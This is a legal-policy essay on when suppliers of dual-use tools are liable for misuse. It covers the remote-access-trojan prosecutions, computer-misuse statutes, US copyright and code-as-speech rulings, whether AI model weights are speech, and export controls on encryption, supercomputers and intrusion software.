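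The indictment named HackForums eight times, which is suggestive but weak proof of what Huddleston intended. The program itself was not conclusive either. Anthony Kasza, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, thought it plausible that the program had a legitimate origin and said it all came down to intent.

Net Seal was the bigger problem. The indictment, quoted in Krebs on Security (2017), alleged that Huddleston let a student named Zachary Shames use it to distribute a keystroke recorder called Limitless, and that Shames made at least a thousand payments to him in return. More than 3,000 people had used Limitless to get into over 16,000 computers. Shames had already pleaded guilty. Allison Nixon of the security firm Flashpoint explained that sellers on HackForums valued anyone who could get payments through, because PayPal kept suspending them. In her view, blocking a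 customer who admitted a crime did not show what Huddleston had built the system for. Prosecutors also relied on chat logs that they had not yet released. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, still guessed that they would struggle to convict such a sympathetic defendant.

Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions on 25 July 2017, so there was no trial. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017), he admitted that he had intended buyers to use his products maliciously. A news story that LASER_oneXM reposted in *Author of Nanocore RAT Pleads Guilty in Court* cites the signed document as saying that he knew of the abuse and supported other malware authors instead of contacting the authorities.

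NanoCore's developer received 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The number of computers that NanoCore's users infected or tried to infect is uncertain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) gives tens of thousands, while the local prosecutors' release of the same day, *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), gives over 100,000.

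### LuminosityLink

Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, for $39.99 to more than 6,000 customers. He too had called it a tool for system administrators, but his marketing made that hard to believe. He advertised that buyers could install it without notifying the computer's user, keep anti-malware software from removing it, steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense and use the victim's machine to attack others. He also used forum posts and group chats, some on HackForums, to help customers who wanted to break into computers.

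When Grubbs learned that the FBI was about to search his flat, he gave his laptop to his roommate to hide. He later moved more than 114 bitcoin out of the business's account. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to access computers unlawfully, conspiring to launder money and removing property to prevent its seizure. He admitted knowing that some customers were controlling computers without the victims' knowledge or permission. The judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison.

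### If the sellers had stayed silent

If each man had offered his program with just a price and a plain list of functions, and had never answered a customer, the prosecutors' evidence would have been the program, the place of sale and whatever the seller knew about his buyers.

Knowledge alone may not make someone an accomplice. *Technology and the guilty mind*, a law journal article on technology providers, uses a drug deal as an example. A passenger who knows where the car is going is not guilty merely for being in it, but someone who knowingly drives the dealer there can be. A silent seller does more than the passenger because he supplies the means, but he knows of no particular crime. If Huddleston had been a silent seller, the charge over NanoCore would probably have failed. The charge over Net Seal might have survived because Shames would still have paid him, but prosecutors would have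 had to prove that he knew what Limitless was for.

Silence would have helped Grubbs less, because few administrators need a program that resists removal by anti-malware software and recruits the computer into attacks on others. Under the German test, a criminal purpose can be evident from the program itself, and an American jury could infer it too. According to a Just Security guide to criminal liability and generative AI, prosecutors can prove a state of mind through circumstantial evidence, and sometimes through wilful blindness, when a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts.

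If prosecutors only need to show that a seller believed misuse was likely, as under the British offence, Huddleston's repeated posts telling customers to stop hacking are evidence against him, because they show he believed customers were hacking. Oddly, he would be harder to convict if he had posted no warnings. The same posts would support his defence if the law required him to want the crimes.

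### Chilling effects and reform

Section 202c seems to have discouraged lawful work in Germany, though nobody measured how much. The developer of KisMAC, a Mac program for examining wireless networks, stopped work in the summer of 2007 and blamed the new law. Other programmers took over the project. The Berlin professor told the court that he had to drop part of his course or risk prosecution. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported great uncertainty among companies, researchers and employees, and argued that criminals could still get their tools from abroad.

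These witnesses opposed the law and had reason to stress its drawbacks. But the uncertainty was reasonable, given the government's own notes, and the court did not resolve most of it until May 2009.

The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies to change Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and the trade body techUK surveyed security professionals in 2020. Four in five said they had worried about breaking the law in their work. The campaign has an interest in the result, and the figure covers the whole Act, including the ban on unauthorised access, so it doesn't show how much of the worry comes from section 3A. In the United States, the law professor James Grimmelmann said of the Huddleston case that developers could hold back even if prosecutors never meant to pursue large companies, "because you never know for sure".

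In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. To also protect people who publish the tools for probing systems, the defence would have to extend to section 3A.

Article 11 of the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, closely follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, including its exclusion for authorised testing. States that join will therefore need to consider both a program's design and its supplier's intent, regardless of any separate controls they place on exporting intrusion software. The UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification.

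### AI models built for hacking

In 2023 a seller on HackForums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual restrictions, for writing malicious code and fraudulent emails. He shut it down that August after press coverage. The advertisements would have been strong evidence of his purpose under any of the three computer-crime laws, much as Grubbs's marketing was.

Publishing a general-purpose model falls outside Article 6 and section 202c, even if the model is very good at hacking and its developer expects some misuse, because the developer did not design it primarily for crime. A person who fine-tunes the model on attack techniques and offers the result to criminals has "adapted" it, so the altered copy can qualify although the original did not. Britain's section 3A can apply to both versions, since it covers data in electronic form, which includes weights. The developer of the original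 would have to argue that they did not believe it was "likely" to be used in an offence.

The treaty can also easily be read to cover hosted access. Its drafters explained "making available" as placing devices online for others to use, including by compiling links to them. Someone who runs a website listing models built for hacking could therefore commit the offence, but only if they intend visitors to use the models for crime.

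Hosts also face a version of Huddleston's problem, because a host that monitors its users learns about misuse, and under a rule like Britain's that knowledge can be evidence that it believed further misuse was likely. Huddleston could also cut off customers, until pirated copies of NanoCore spread beyond his control. A legislature that copied the British wording for AI models would need a defence for hosts that act promptly on the misuse they find, because otherwise hosts would have a reason not to monitor their users.

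## US court rulings on publishing code and tools that others misuse

When people use a product to copy music or films illegally, the copyright owners usually sue the company that supplies it, because the company is easier to find than its customers. The US Copyright Act does not state when a supplier is liable for a customer's copying, so judges worked out the rules, mostly in civil suits for damages. Some software suppliers also argued that their code was speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, so a law against distributing code may have to meet conditions that a drug law does not.

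### From the video recorder to the internet provider

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over unlawful copying by some buyers of its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. It borrowed a principle from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary articles of trade, and held that a seller is not liable if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because many owners recorded broadcasts only to watch them later, which the Court held was lawful. Sony's knowledge that some buyers would infringe did not make it liable.

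The *Sony* rule is the reverse of a capability-based ban. It protects the seller of a product that can be put to enough legitimate use, however much harm the product also does. Nearly any general-purpose model would qualify for this protection.

The Supreme Court considered the limits of that protection in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users swap files directly with each other, and the studios' expert found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted works. The lower courts accepted the companies' defence that people could also use the programs to share lawful files, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that *Sony* stops a court from inferring a bad purpose from a product's design alone, but does not protect a company when other evidence shows that purpose. A company is liable if it distributes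 a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by clear statements or other active steps.

Much of the evidence came from inside the companies. When Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, was losing a copyright suit, StreamCast prepared advertisements to win over Napster's users. StreamCast's technology chief wrote that "the goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because the publicity would help. Both companies helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films. Neither tried to build a filter for copyrighted files, and both sold advertising, so they earned more as the copying grew. The Court added that the missing filter and the advertising income would not have been enough without the other evidence. It also didn't matter whether the planned advertisements ever reached the public, because they were evidence of what StreamCast wanted.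 A plaintiff can therefore use private emails against a distributor whom an objective purpose test would miss.

The Justices disagreed on whether the software would have passed the *Sony* test. About a tenth of the files seemed to be lawful. Three Justices thought this was enough, three thought the record did not show that the software passed, and the Court's opinion left the question open.

In the third case, the internet provider Cox Communications kept serving subscribers after copyright owners had repeatedly reported their accounts for illegal downloads. A host that monitors its users faces the same problem with known offenders. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the verdict without dissent.

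Under *Cox v. Sony*, a provider is contributorily liable, meaning liable for helping somebody else infringe, only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can show that intent in just two ways. One is to prove inducement, meaning that the provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts" (Justice Thomas's opinion, quoted in Mann, *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*). The other is to prove that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or "commercially significant" lawful use. Knowing that people will infringe is not enough, even if the provider knows which subscribers they are. Cox had not marketed its service for piracy and had repeatedly discouraged it, and people use the internet for many other things.

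The rule formally requires intent, but a plaintiff can prove intent with evidence of capability alone. If a product is useful only for infringement, a court will infer that its maker intended infringement.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had closed off other grounds of liability for no good reason. She also worried that online services would have little reason to cut off repeat infringers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects services from copyright claims if they do so and meet other conditions, but services that face almost no liability don't need that protection. Under the majority's rule, a host can monitor its users without becoming liable merely for having records of misuse, but it has less reason to act on what it finds.

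The decision will make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users generate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). But it does not cover a developer's own copying, for example to train a model. It also does not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine for defendants who profit directly from infringement they have the right and ability to stop. An appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A company that hosts a model and charges for each request might find that argument harder to make, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot control downloaded copies.

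*Cox* is also a copyright ruling, and the majority stressed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's conduct, it normally says so in a statute. Congress had done that for drug paraphernalia, so after *Posters 'N' Things* a bong seller can be imprisoned based on a level of knowledge that would not make an internet provider liable for damages. If a legislature wants knowledge to be enough for liability over AI models, it should write that into the statute.

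### Three tests for a banned tool

Congress did write such a rule for tools that break copy protection. Section 1201 of the copyright title of the US Code, part of the 1998 Act, forbids supplying a technology, product or service that meets any one of three tests.

| Test in section 1201 | What it looks at | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is primarily designed or produced to get round a protection measure | Design | The code and how its author built it |
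| It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that | Use | What customers do with it, and whether anyone would pay for its other functions |
| The supplier, or a partner acting with the supplier's knowledge, markets it for that use | Intent | Advertisements, instructions and forum posts |

The word "or" joins the tests, as it did in the Analogue Act, but here judges have applied it as written, so meeting any one test is enough. A supplier who says nothing about piracy can still break the law through the tool's design, and an ordinary tool can become unlawful because of an advertisement. The test on use is stricter than *Sony*, because a merely possible lawful use does not protect the supplier. It also fits free software badly, since a researcher's free tool may have an important but noncommercial use.

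A film industry lawsuit tested the "primarily designed" limb. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager and others wrote DeCSS, a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, and Eric Corley posted it on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*. The defence argued that people needed the program to build a DVD player for computers running Linux. The trial judge held that this motive was immaterial because the program's function was to unlock DVDs. His reading made "primarily designed" close to a capability-based trigger, whereas the German constitutional court looked for the developer's intention when it interpreted a similar phrase. The US injunction barred Corley from posting the program and from linking to other sites that carried it.

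Section 1201 has exceptions for some encryption research and security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also allow people to break particular kinds of protection for purposes such as teaching or repair. But the Librarian's exemptions apply only to the person who breaks the protection, not to anyone who supplies the tool, so someone may be allowed to unlock a device but have no lawful supplier to buy the tool from. A rule that exempted researchers who use AI models, but not the people who send them the models, would have the same flaw.

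Lawmakers have since used similar wording for voice cloning. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024, lets people sue anyone who makes available software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. This is roughly the design test without the other two tests, and "purpose or function" leaves open whether the maker's aim or the tool's behaviour should decide the case. The wording is easy to apply to a model trained on one singer's recordings without her permission, but hard to apply to a general program that can copy any voice from a short sample, because audiobook narrators may use it on their own voices and fraudsters on other people's.

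A bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would create a similar federal right. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, describes it as a new intellectual property right that would let people control digital replicas of themselves. The bill would also prohibit offering a product or service "primarily designed" to make unauthorised deepfakes, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, specifies that this means replicas of specific real people. On that reading, the ban would probably cover a tool built to copy one singer's voice but not a general voice cloner.

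Platforms that follow the bill's removal procedures would owe at most $25,000 for each work, compared with up to $750,000 for those that do not. Suppliers of banned tools could not use this protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, though some senators wanted changes to avoid chilling speech. LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's order to send the bill on, with a substitute text, as the latest step. Neither the Senate nor the House has passed it.

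### When code counts as speech

The first American rulings on whether code is speech came in cases brought by two professors who wanted to publish encryption programs. Export rules then required a government licence to put such programs online. The appeals courts in both cases distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, the machine instructions a computer makes from it.

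In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and to review each other's work. It gave no opinion on object code. The court later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not decide whether the export rules on encryption were valid.

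The government can still restrict code that is protected as speech. The Sixth Circuit told the lower court to use intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction can stand if it serves a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The Second Circuit applied the same standard to DeCSS in *Universal v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that both source and object code could be speech when one programmer sends them to another, but it upheld section 1201 because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD rather than any information a reader could get from the code.

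The newest appeals ruling is narrower. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit unanimously rejected a challenge to a 2018 New Jersey law on digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law makes it a crime to distribute them to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The challengers were a gun-rights group and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator.

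Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. Krause rejected the comparison with music because nobody uses a score for a purely functional task. Robbing a bank may be a good way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't make the robbery speech. A court must look at the facts: what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

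The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company had alleged that its files had technical, artistic and political value, but it did not explain which files the law covered or what ideas they conveyed, and it declined the trial judge's invitation to add these details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) observed that the ruling still improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, provided judges find it expressive enough.

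The ruling also helps drafters of capability-based triggers. The company had argued that the words "may be used" were too vague, since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The court answered that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt resolves close cases. The same words would work much less well in a law on AI and hacking, because almost any competent model "may be used" to help with some part of a break-in, whereas a gun file either produces a working part or doesn't.

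New Jersey's law also depends on who receives the file. Defense Distributed has continued to publish by screening visitors and refusing unlicensed people in the state. An AI developer could screen downloads the same way, although an approved recipient could still pass the weights on.

In August 2026 the company and the gun-rights group asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026), shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. One of the petition's two questions is which court should have heard the case, so the Justices could take it without deciding anything about code.

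### Whether weights are speech

None of these rulings was about AI models. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) applied the older ones and concluded that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build and run a model but not its weights. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they wanted to know which restrictions would survive in court.

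Mark and Scher reason that Bernstein won because he used his program to communicate with other people. Training algorithms resemble his source code because people write them in a readable language, usually Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. A court might still give a company's commercial algorithms less protection than a professor's. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or discusses them number by number. There may be trillions of them, and even specialists largely can't explain how they produce an answer. Because weights instruct a machine, Mark and Scher compare them to object code.

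This comparison is the weakest step in Mark and Scher's argument. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but the Ninth Circuit left the question open, and in *Corley* the Second Circuit accepted that object code can be speech between programmers. The Third Circuit's later gun-file ruling better supports their conclusion, since a developer would struggle to explain what the weights communicate to a reader. But a laboratory that sends weights to other scientists so they can check a published finding is doing something close to what Bernstein did. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the same file might be speech in that exchange but not when a company uploads it for the public to run.

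Mark and Scher also set out the main objection, which is that a language model's function is to produce language, so it may be impossible to separate what it does from what it expresses. They accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person writes with a model as that person's own speech. They also cite the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that the Supreme Court has protected foreign propaganda for the sake of the people who want to read it. On this view, a ban on weights restricts what downloaders can write and read, even if the weights themselves are not speech. There is some precedent for protecting the means of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.

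Defense Distributed (2026) makes a broader argument about code in its petition, asking whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". If the Court said yes, publishers of weights would still have to show that weights are communicative, but they would no longer need the further evidence that the Third Circuit asks for.

The listener argument seems to me the strongest one for protecting weights, but it would not defeat every restriction.

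Even if a court agreed that weights are speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at a dangerous skill such as hacking, and section 1201 survived that standard in *Corley*. A law aimed at opinions would be much harder to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling certain data to drug marketers. The Court assumed the data was a mere commodity but still ruled against the state, because the state wanted to suppress the marketers' message. A ban on models that give political answers the government dislikes would probably fail for the same reason, whether or not weights are speech.

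### Why an intent element helps

Written instructions are plainly speech, so US law on instructions for crime relies heavily on intent. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A manual that somebody might follow years later would rarely meet that test.

In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following instructions in *Hit Man*, a book that Paladin Enterprises sold by mail. The families sued Paladin for aiding the murders. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known that they would. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because helping a murderer is not abstract advocacy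 even when the help consists of words. But it warned that the result might differ for a publisher who only foresaw or knew that someone could misuse the information. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, so no jury decided whether a publisher would have been liable without that concession.

Congress took the same approach in 1999 with section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which covers teaching people to make bombs and weapons of mass destruction. It is a crime to teach or distribute such information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or to teach it to a particular person while knowing that this person intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Neither part covers a chemistry teacher or encyclopaedia publisher who only realises that some stranger might misuse the information.

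If a legislature copied section 842(p) for AI models, the developer of an ordinary open-weight model would also avoid liability, because it does not intend a crime and does not know who downloads the files. A host could be liable if it knew that a particular customer was planning an attack and kept answering their questions. The knowledge part of the law would therefore apply more easily to hosted access than to published weights.

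An intent element helps such a law survive because it excludes people who share information for ordinary reasons. The conduct still covered resembles taking part in a crime, which legislatures may punish even when the participant only supplied words. Requiring intent also reduces the chilling effect, since speakers know their own purposes better than they can predict a stranger's actions. A law that restricts speech without any mental element is at risk of being struck down. New Jersey's Daniel's Law restricts publishing the home addresses of judges and some other officials, and the state's Supreme Court found that people who sue under it need not prove a state of mind. First Amendment experts told Law360 that this finding had probably doomed the statute (*NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*).

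The gun-file law and the design test in section 1201 do not depend on the distributor's purpose, and both have survived so far. The Third Circuit did not find that the gun files were speech, and the Second Circuit upheld section 1201 because it targeted a function. An intent element in a law on weights would therefore help protect the law if a court ruled that weights are speech, but the law would no longer cover a careless developer with a very dangerous model.

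### Permission before publication

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it is published. US courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication, because an official can block lawful speech without proving a crime. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

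Mark and Scher treat an order classifying AI research as secret as a classic prior restraint, lawful only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They treat licensing the release of models as an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if the procedure protects the applicant. The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The Ninth Circuit found in *Bernstein* that the encryption licensing rules lacked adequate safeguards of this kind.

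A licensing rule for model weights raises the problem of prior restraint, or blocking speech before publication, only if weights are speech, though other constitutional limits apply either way. If they are speech, the law's usual preference for punishing people after publication is a poor fit for files that nobody can recall. A similar problem arose in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

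Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for model releases could satisfy the courts, but they doubt that agencies can keep up with AI. Both points affect how long an agency should have to decide on a license. An agency that needs many months to test a model would want a long deadline, while a court that treated model weights as speech would want a short one. Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring developers to submit a model for testing before its planned release, so that much of the review is done before the deadline starts to run.

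## Export controls on encryption, computers and intrusion software

The United States already requires a licence to export some dual-use software, but not to publish it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and know-how that also have military or other dangerous uses. An exporter who needs a licence must get it before sending anything, and the bureau can refuse. Emailing a program to a customer abroad is an export, and so is giving controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States.

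### The control list and the forbidden uses

Export controls depend partly on what the item is. The Commerce Control List describes items by technical features, such as a computer's speed, and an exporter uses that description and the destination to determine whether a licence is needed. For some listed items, a licence exception lets the exporter skip the application if the sale meets stated conditions.

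The other half depends on who will receive the item and what they will do with it. These rules also cover items not on the list, as *15 C.F.R. Part 742* explains. An exporter needs a licence to send even an ordinary product if it knows that the recipient will use the product for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles, though this varies somewhat by country. Similar rules cover military users in countries such as China and Russia, and organisations on a public government list.

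The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer this awareness when a person consciously disregards or deliberately avoids the facts. An exporter who thinks a customer will very probably misuse a product therefore "knows" it under the export rules, though the same belief would fall short of the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, dates the export standard to 1996 and sums it up as the question "What did you really think was happening?" The U.S. Department of Commerce (2004) proposed changing the definition, but the old wording is still in force.

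The bureau can also decide for itself that a particular export or customer needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of forbidden use, and notify the company. The company must then stop, even if the goods are already on their way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a notice to Anthropic that exports of two of its AI models needed a licence.

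### Published software

Export controls normally don't apply to software or technology that is already public. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, unclassified software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. This includes material made available through libraries, open conferences or public websites, and manuscripts sent to journals that may print them.

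This exclusion lets scientists publish without asking permission. Oddly, it also means that emailing a controlled program to one foreign colleague may require a licence, while posting the same program for the whole world usually does not. The two exceptions are some published encryption software and files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun, which remain controlled.

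### Encryption and the length of a key

The special treatment of encryption is left over from a dispute in the 1990s. An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, which is a string of bits, and an eavesdropper can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys. A computer that tested a million keys a second would need about 13 days to try every 40-bit key, but nearly 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key.

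Until the end of 1996, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits, while stronger products usually needed individual licences. At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover users' keys.

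Key length is a very clear legal limit, because an exporter, an official and a judge will all read the same number. But a key of a given length protects less as computers get faster. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to break a 40-bit key in about eight days. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. American companies that obeyed the export limits therefore sold products that a determined amateur could break, while foreign competitors sold stronger ones. Online banking and shopping also needed better protection, and Bernstein and Junger were challenging the licensing rules in court.

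In January 2000 the government stopped limiting key length for most retail encryption products. Companies could export them to most countries at any strength after a one-time technical review, and programmers could post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Parts of the old system survived for years. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) exempted university teaching from export control, but the exemption did not cover controlled encryption software. By 2015 key length mainly determined who had to do paperwork. Mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits still had to go through a government review before it could leave the strictest category, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

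The rules for open source encryption are now light. Publicly available source code falls outside the regulations if its developer meets a few conditions, and so does the compiled program if its source code qualifies. Since 2021, developers have had to email the government only about code that uses "non-standard cryptography", meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

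### Computers and MTOPS

The limits on computers went out of date faster. The Commerce Department rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required an export licence for machines above a threshold that depended on the destination. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and exports to countries such as Iran and Libya were essentially impossible. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

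| In force | Highest MTOPS without a licence, tier 3 |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| Shortly before August 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| End of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures up to August 2000 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), and the later ones come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). According to the 2002 report, the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993, which works out to doubling about every ten months.

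Officials tried to keep the limit above the speed of computers sold in ordinary shops. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip already exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers. The President's report to Congress justified the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS by predicting that eight-processor machines running at 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available early in 2001.

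In its 2000 report, GAO called the whole system ineffective because it controlled computers one at a time. Anyone could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster, and clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had built such a cluster.

Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS had become an invalid measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. Experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. It was also unclear what the limit was protecting. A 1998 study had identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report discussed only 22 of them.

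The evidence on clusters was mixed. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. The State Department thought clustering had made the computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine. By 2002 GAO was closer to the Defense Department's view, and warned that the 190,000 limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build.

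That limit also seems to have come too early. The President's report named ten companies that would sell computers of about this speed by early 2002, but GAO found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. Commerce officials had done no formal study of what foreign companies were selling, because the industry had made its case informally. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had criticised the 1996 increase for relying on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that exports of the computers couldn't be controlled. When everyone expects a limit to become outdated, manufacturers can always argue for raising it, and an agency that relies on their forecasts can't easily tell when those forecasts are wrong.

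By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with the Weighted TeraFLOP, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). This unit counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second, adjusted for the type of processor. It probably described the hardware better, but it was still only a rough guide to what a buyer could do with the machine.

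The 1996 rules for tier 3 also made the limit depend on the buyer, and left the exporter to decide whether a customer was military. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, several computers went to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence in 1997. Congress responded by requiring exporters to tell the Commerce Department before shipping such computers to countries of concern. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected in writing within ten days, the sale needed a licence. In 2002 GAO reported that the United States had been unable to monitor how buyers in places such as China used many of the exported computers.

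### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 of them by 2015, that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013, amid concern about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, it added tools for "intrusion software" to its list. The definition contains no number. Software qualifies if somebody specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things:

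- extract data from the device, or change data on it
- alter the normal path of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside

The controls cover products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy-protection software are exempt.

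The definition describes spyware well, but it also describes much of what penetration testers do, since they have to get past antivirus programs and make computers run outside instructions. The campaign group Privacy International cautiously welcomed the 2013 decision. It also observed, in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, that a control list needs a clear and objective description of each item, which is difficult to write when surveillance products resemble legitimate ones.

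In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version of the controls, which would require a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau said they would cover penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It would by default refuse a licence for any product with "zero-day" capability, the ability to exploit flaws that have no fix yet. Applicants would have to hand over relevant source code on request. The bureau acknowledged that it did not know what the effects would be, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

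The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments. According to its *Information Security Controls* (2021), many objected that the definitions were too broad and technically inaccurate, and that licensing would burden legitimate business. Many also feared that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple security research. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may need to send the company working exploit code, and the flaw would stay unfixed while they waited for a licence.

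These were mostly predictions by people with a stake in the result, about a rule that never took effect in that form. But other countries had already adopted the 2013 text, and at least one reported case fits the predictions. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, and the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, blamed the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the controls. It is unclear how much research the controls discouraged overall.

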